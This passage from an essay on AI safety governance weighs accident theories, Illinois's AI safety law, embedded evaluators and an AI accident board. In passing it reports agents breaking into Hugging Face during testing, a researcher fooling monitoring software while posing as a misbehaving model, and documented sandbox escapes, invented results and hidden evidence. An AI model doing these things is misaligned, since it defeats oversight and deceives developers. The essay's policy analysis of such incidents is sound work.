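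Downer's argument is a reason to plan for a system's failure if nobody can show that the system is reliable enough. Perrow's advice to limit the damage also means planning for failure, although he and Downer disagree about why accidents happen.

### When the remedies get in each other's way

Some of these remedies conflict. Perrow's warning that safeguards add interactions applies even to seemingly prudent ones, such as an extra monitor, an approval step or an outside auditor. How many interactions a safeguard adds depends on its design. A monitor that only reads records adds very few connections, whereas OpenAI's package store connected sandboxes that were supposed to be separate. It therefore makes sense to remove hazards first, then add safeguards that have few connections and do not share a cause of failure with the existing ones.

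Perrow's dilemma about control also applies here. Fast-moving trouble calls for central command, but the people closest to an unusual event understand it best. One way round this is to let anyone stop the work but only a few people restart it. This suits most AI training and testing, where a pause loses only time and money. On 27 June, for example, the on-call staff could have halted the hacking test for a day with little loss.

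Needless halts can still be frequent when many people have the power to stop a run. If 500 employees have that power and each uses it needlessly once in five years, the company has 100 needless halts a year, about two a week. Stopping an agent that is helping to run a hospital or a power grid may also do more harm than the fault, so such an agent needs a fallback that people have rehearsed.

Slow change conflicts with quick repairs. Suppose that a known fault in an agent causes two serious harms a day, and that thoroughly testing the fix would take 30 days. Waiting then costs 60 harms. Releasing the fix today carries a 1 per cent chance of introducing a new fault that causes 1,000 harms before anybody notices, so the expected cost is

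1/100 × 1,000 = 10

The developer should release the fix at once. But if the new fault could cause 100,000 harms, the expected number of harms rises to 1,000, and waiting is better. Releasing the fix to a few users first can reduce the harm from rushing, provided the new fault harms people one at a time.

The conflict over learning from accidents has no such compromise. Suppose that a technology starts with a 1 in 10 chance of a serious accident each year, and that engineers learn enough from each accident to halve the risk. After seven accidents the risk is

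1/10 × (1/2)⁷ = 1/1,280

An industry can survive seven plane crashes and learn from them, but nobody can learn this way from accidents that each kill a million people. Developers would have to learn from near misses instead, which helps only if the near misses resemble the accidents themselves.

Kolt and colleagues argue that where harm can spread quickly, regulators should act before they understand it well. They compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best early, when least is known. Regulators who act early will sometimes be wrong, since they are no less fallible than engineers. Kolt and colleagues therefore want rules that change as new information comes in. But rules that are easy to tighten may also be easy to loosen, and Dekker's theory suggests that companies will push to loosen them.

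### What the law requires

The governor of Illinois signed the state's AI safety law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, five days before the break-in at Hugging Face. California and New York already had similar laws, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares the three. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Illinois allows only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

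The version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed requires developers to report four kinds of incident. Three require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only under the fourth, and lawyers could dispute every part of that definition.

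Under the law, companies will therefore report few of the small errors that the high reliability school wants people to report. Barkett and colleagues recommend copying the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets American aviation workers report mistakes anonymously and without blame. In Illinois, incident reports also go to the attorney general, who can sue the company. That may help punish negligence, but it gives a company reason to write as little as possible. Under the Senate's text, the reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state only has to publish anonymised, combined information, starting by 2029, from which other developers could learn little.

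Illinois is also the first of the three states to require an independent audit every year. The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It starts in 2028, so nobody knows yet how well it will work.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month, their companies and other leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

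Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work with access like an employee's. Clubic's French report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms. Six METR employees have desks at the company and can use its internal tools, but they cannot see customer data, protected conversations with lawyers or, in general, the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can remove passages in narrow categories that both sides know in advance. METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far.

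There is already some evidence that this kind of access is useful. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. METR still thought current models would find this very hard, because monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. Testing only the finished model would not have revealed the weakness in the monitoring or the reason it was less serious than it seemed.

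Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar point about the Hugging Face incident, which arose long before any release. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it does such evaluations. But its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

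Financial ties between evaluators and AI companies are another difficulty. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company they do other significant business with. METR has no such tie, but it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If its methods miss a type of risk, both companies may be falsely reassured about it.

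The promises can also drift. When OpenAI announced its first agreements with evaluators in November, it presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, did not mention Altman's stronger promise. If the programme never grows to match that promise, people may come to judge OpenAI by the accord alone.

### What an accident board can do

The NTSB investigated both the Alaska and the Aloha accidents. It is independent of the FAA and the industry, and can subpoena documents and testimony. It cannot order changes, and the FAA decides whether to follow its recommendations. Its influence comes largely from publishing its findings, including unwelcome ones about the FAA.

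METR has called for something similar in AI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies would record every serious case in which an agent acts against its developers' or users' intentions, and independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst cases. Investigators would ask what the agents were trying to do, which training had encouraged it, and whether the planned fixes would remove the cause. METR had documented 44 incidents at several companies by May 2026, including sandbox escapes, invented results and attempts to hide the evidence.

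To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. Wijk and colleagues could not run the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had locked it away. Their remit also excluded the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems, according to METR (2026).

| | NTSB | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Illinois auditor |
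|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who starts it** | the board or the law | OpenAI | Anthropic | the law, every year |
| **Access** | subpoena | what OpenAI agreed to show | close to an employee's | all material reasonably needed |
| **Publication** | in full | OpenAI could remove non-public information | Anthropic can remove narrow categories | the company publishes a redacted copy |
| **Can order changes** | no | no | no | no |

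None of the four can force a company to change. The important difference is that the NTSB does not need a company's consent to start or continue an investigation.

Unlike the NTSB, an AI board would have to choose among tens of thousands of incidents. Barkett and colleagues also note that the necessary expertise builds up inside the companies. The NTSB partly solves this problem by letting manufacturers help establish the facts while its own staff write the conclusions. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. By then a company may have replaced the model, so a board would need to publish basic facts early.

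### Can an audit become part of the drift?

An audit can make a risky practice look safe, as the FAA's approval did for Alaska Airlines' longer maintenance intervals. An auditor in Illinois checks whether a company has complied with the act, which mainly requires the company to write a safety framework and follow it. The company decides how strict the framework is, so it could weaken the framework a little every year and still pass every audit.

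The law offers some protection by requiring a company to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The Senate's text also bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other or making the fee depend on the result. But the company chooses the auditor and can choose a more agreeable one the next year. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, or at most 0.2 and 0.6 per cent, respectively, of the annual revenue of any company the audit rule covers.

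This is a reason to design audits better rather than abandon them. A competent auditor with a grease gun could have discovered that mechanics were not greasing Alaska Airlines' jackscrews properly. Audits are good at detecting when a company breaks its commitments, but poor at detecting when the commitments themselves are weak. Auditors could catch more weak commitments if they compared each version of a company's framework with the first version, and if someone other than the company appointed them.

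### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor ask instead how well society could cope when something goes wrong. They recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict. Many of their measures, including early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, would suit all three theories. They expect these measures to help however AI develops.

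They reject "nonproliferation", meaning policies that keep powerful AI in the hands of a few, such as licences to build it or a ban on publishing models for anyone to use. They think such policies are unenforceable because the knowledge has already spread and costs keep falling. They also expect these policies to leave more applications relying on the same few models, a danger they compare to the worms that spread in the 2000s, when so many computers ran Windows. Perrow also wanted to avoid concentrating danger in one place.

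He would be less comfortable with their support for competition and the open release of models, which they admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend this cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course. But nobody can recall a published model, so a government that changes course may act too late.

The Hugging Face incident partly supports both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, not development, and that people would trust a system with important tasks only after it had performed well on minor ones. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while still being tested, so that check came too late. But Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents before OpenAI knew about the attack, and a resilient society would rely on this kind of defense.

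Resilience and learning from accidents both depend on surviving the accident. The case for resilience is strong when an agent overpays refunds or breaks into a company's servers, because the damage is limited and people can repair it. Preparation may not be enough for an accident that could kill millions, and Perrow's advice not to build the system at all becomes much harder to dismiss. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can put a meaningful probability on such an accident. If they are right, probability estimates are a poor basis for deciding whether to go ahead or stop.
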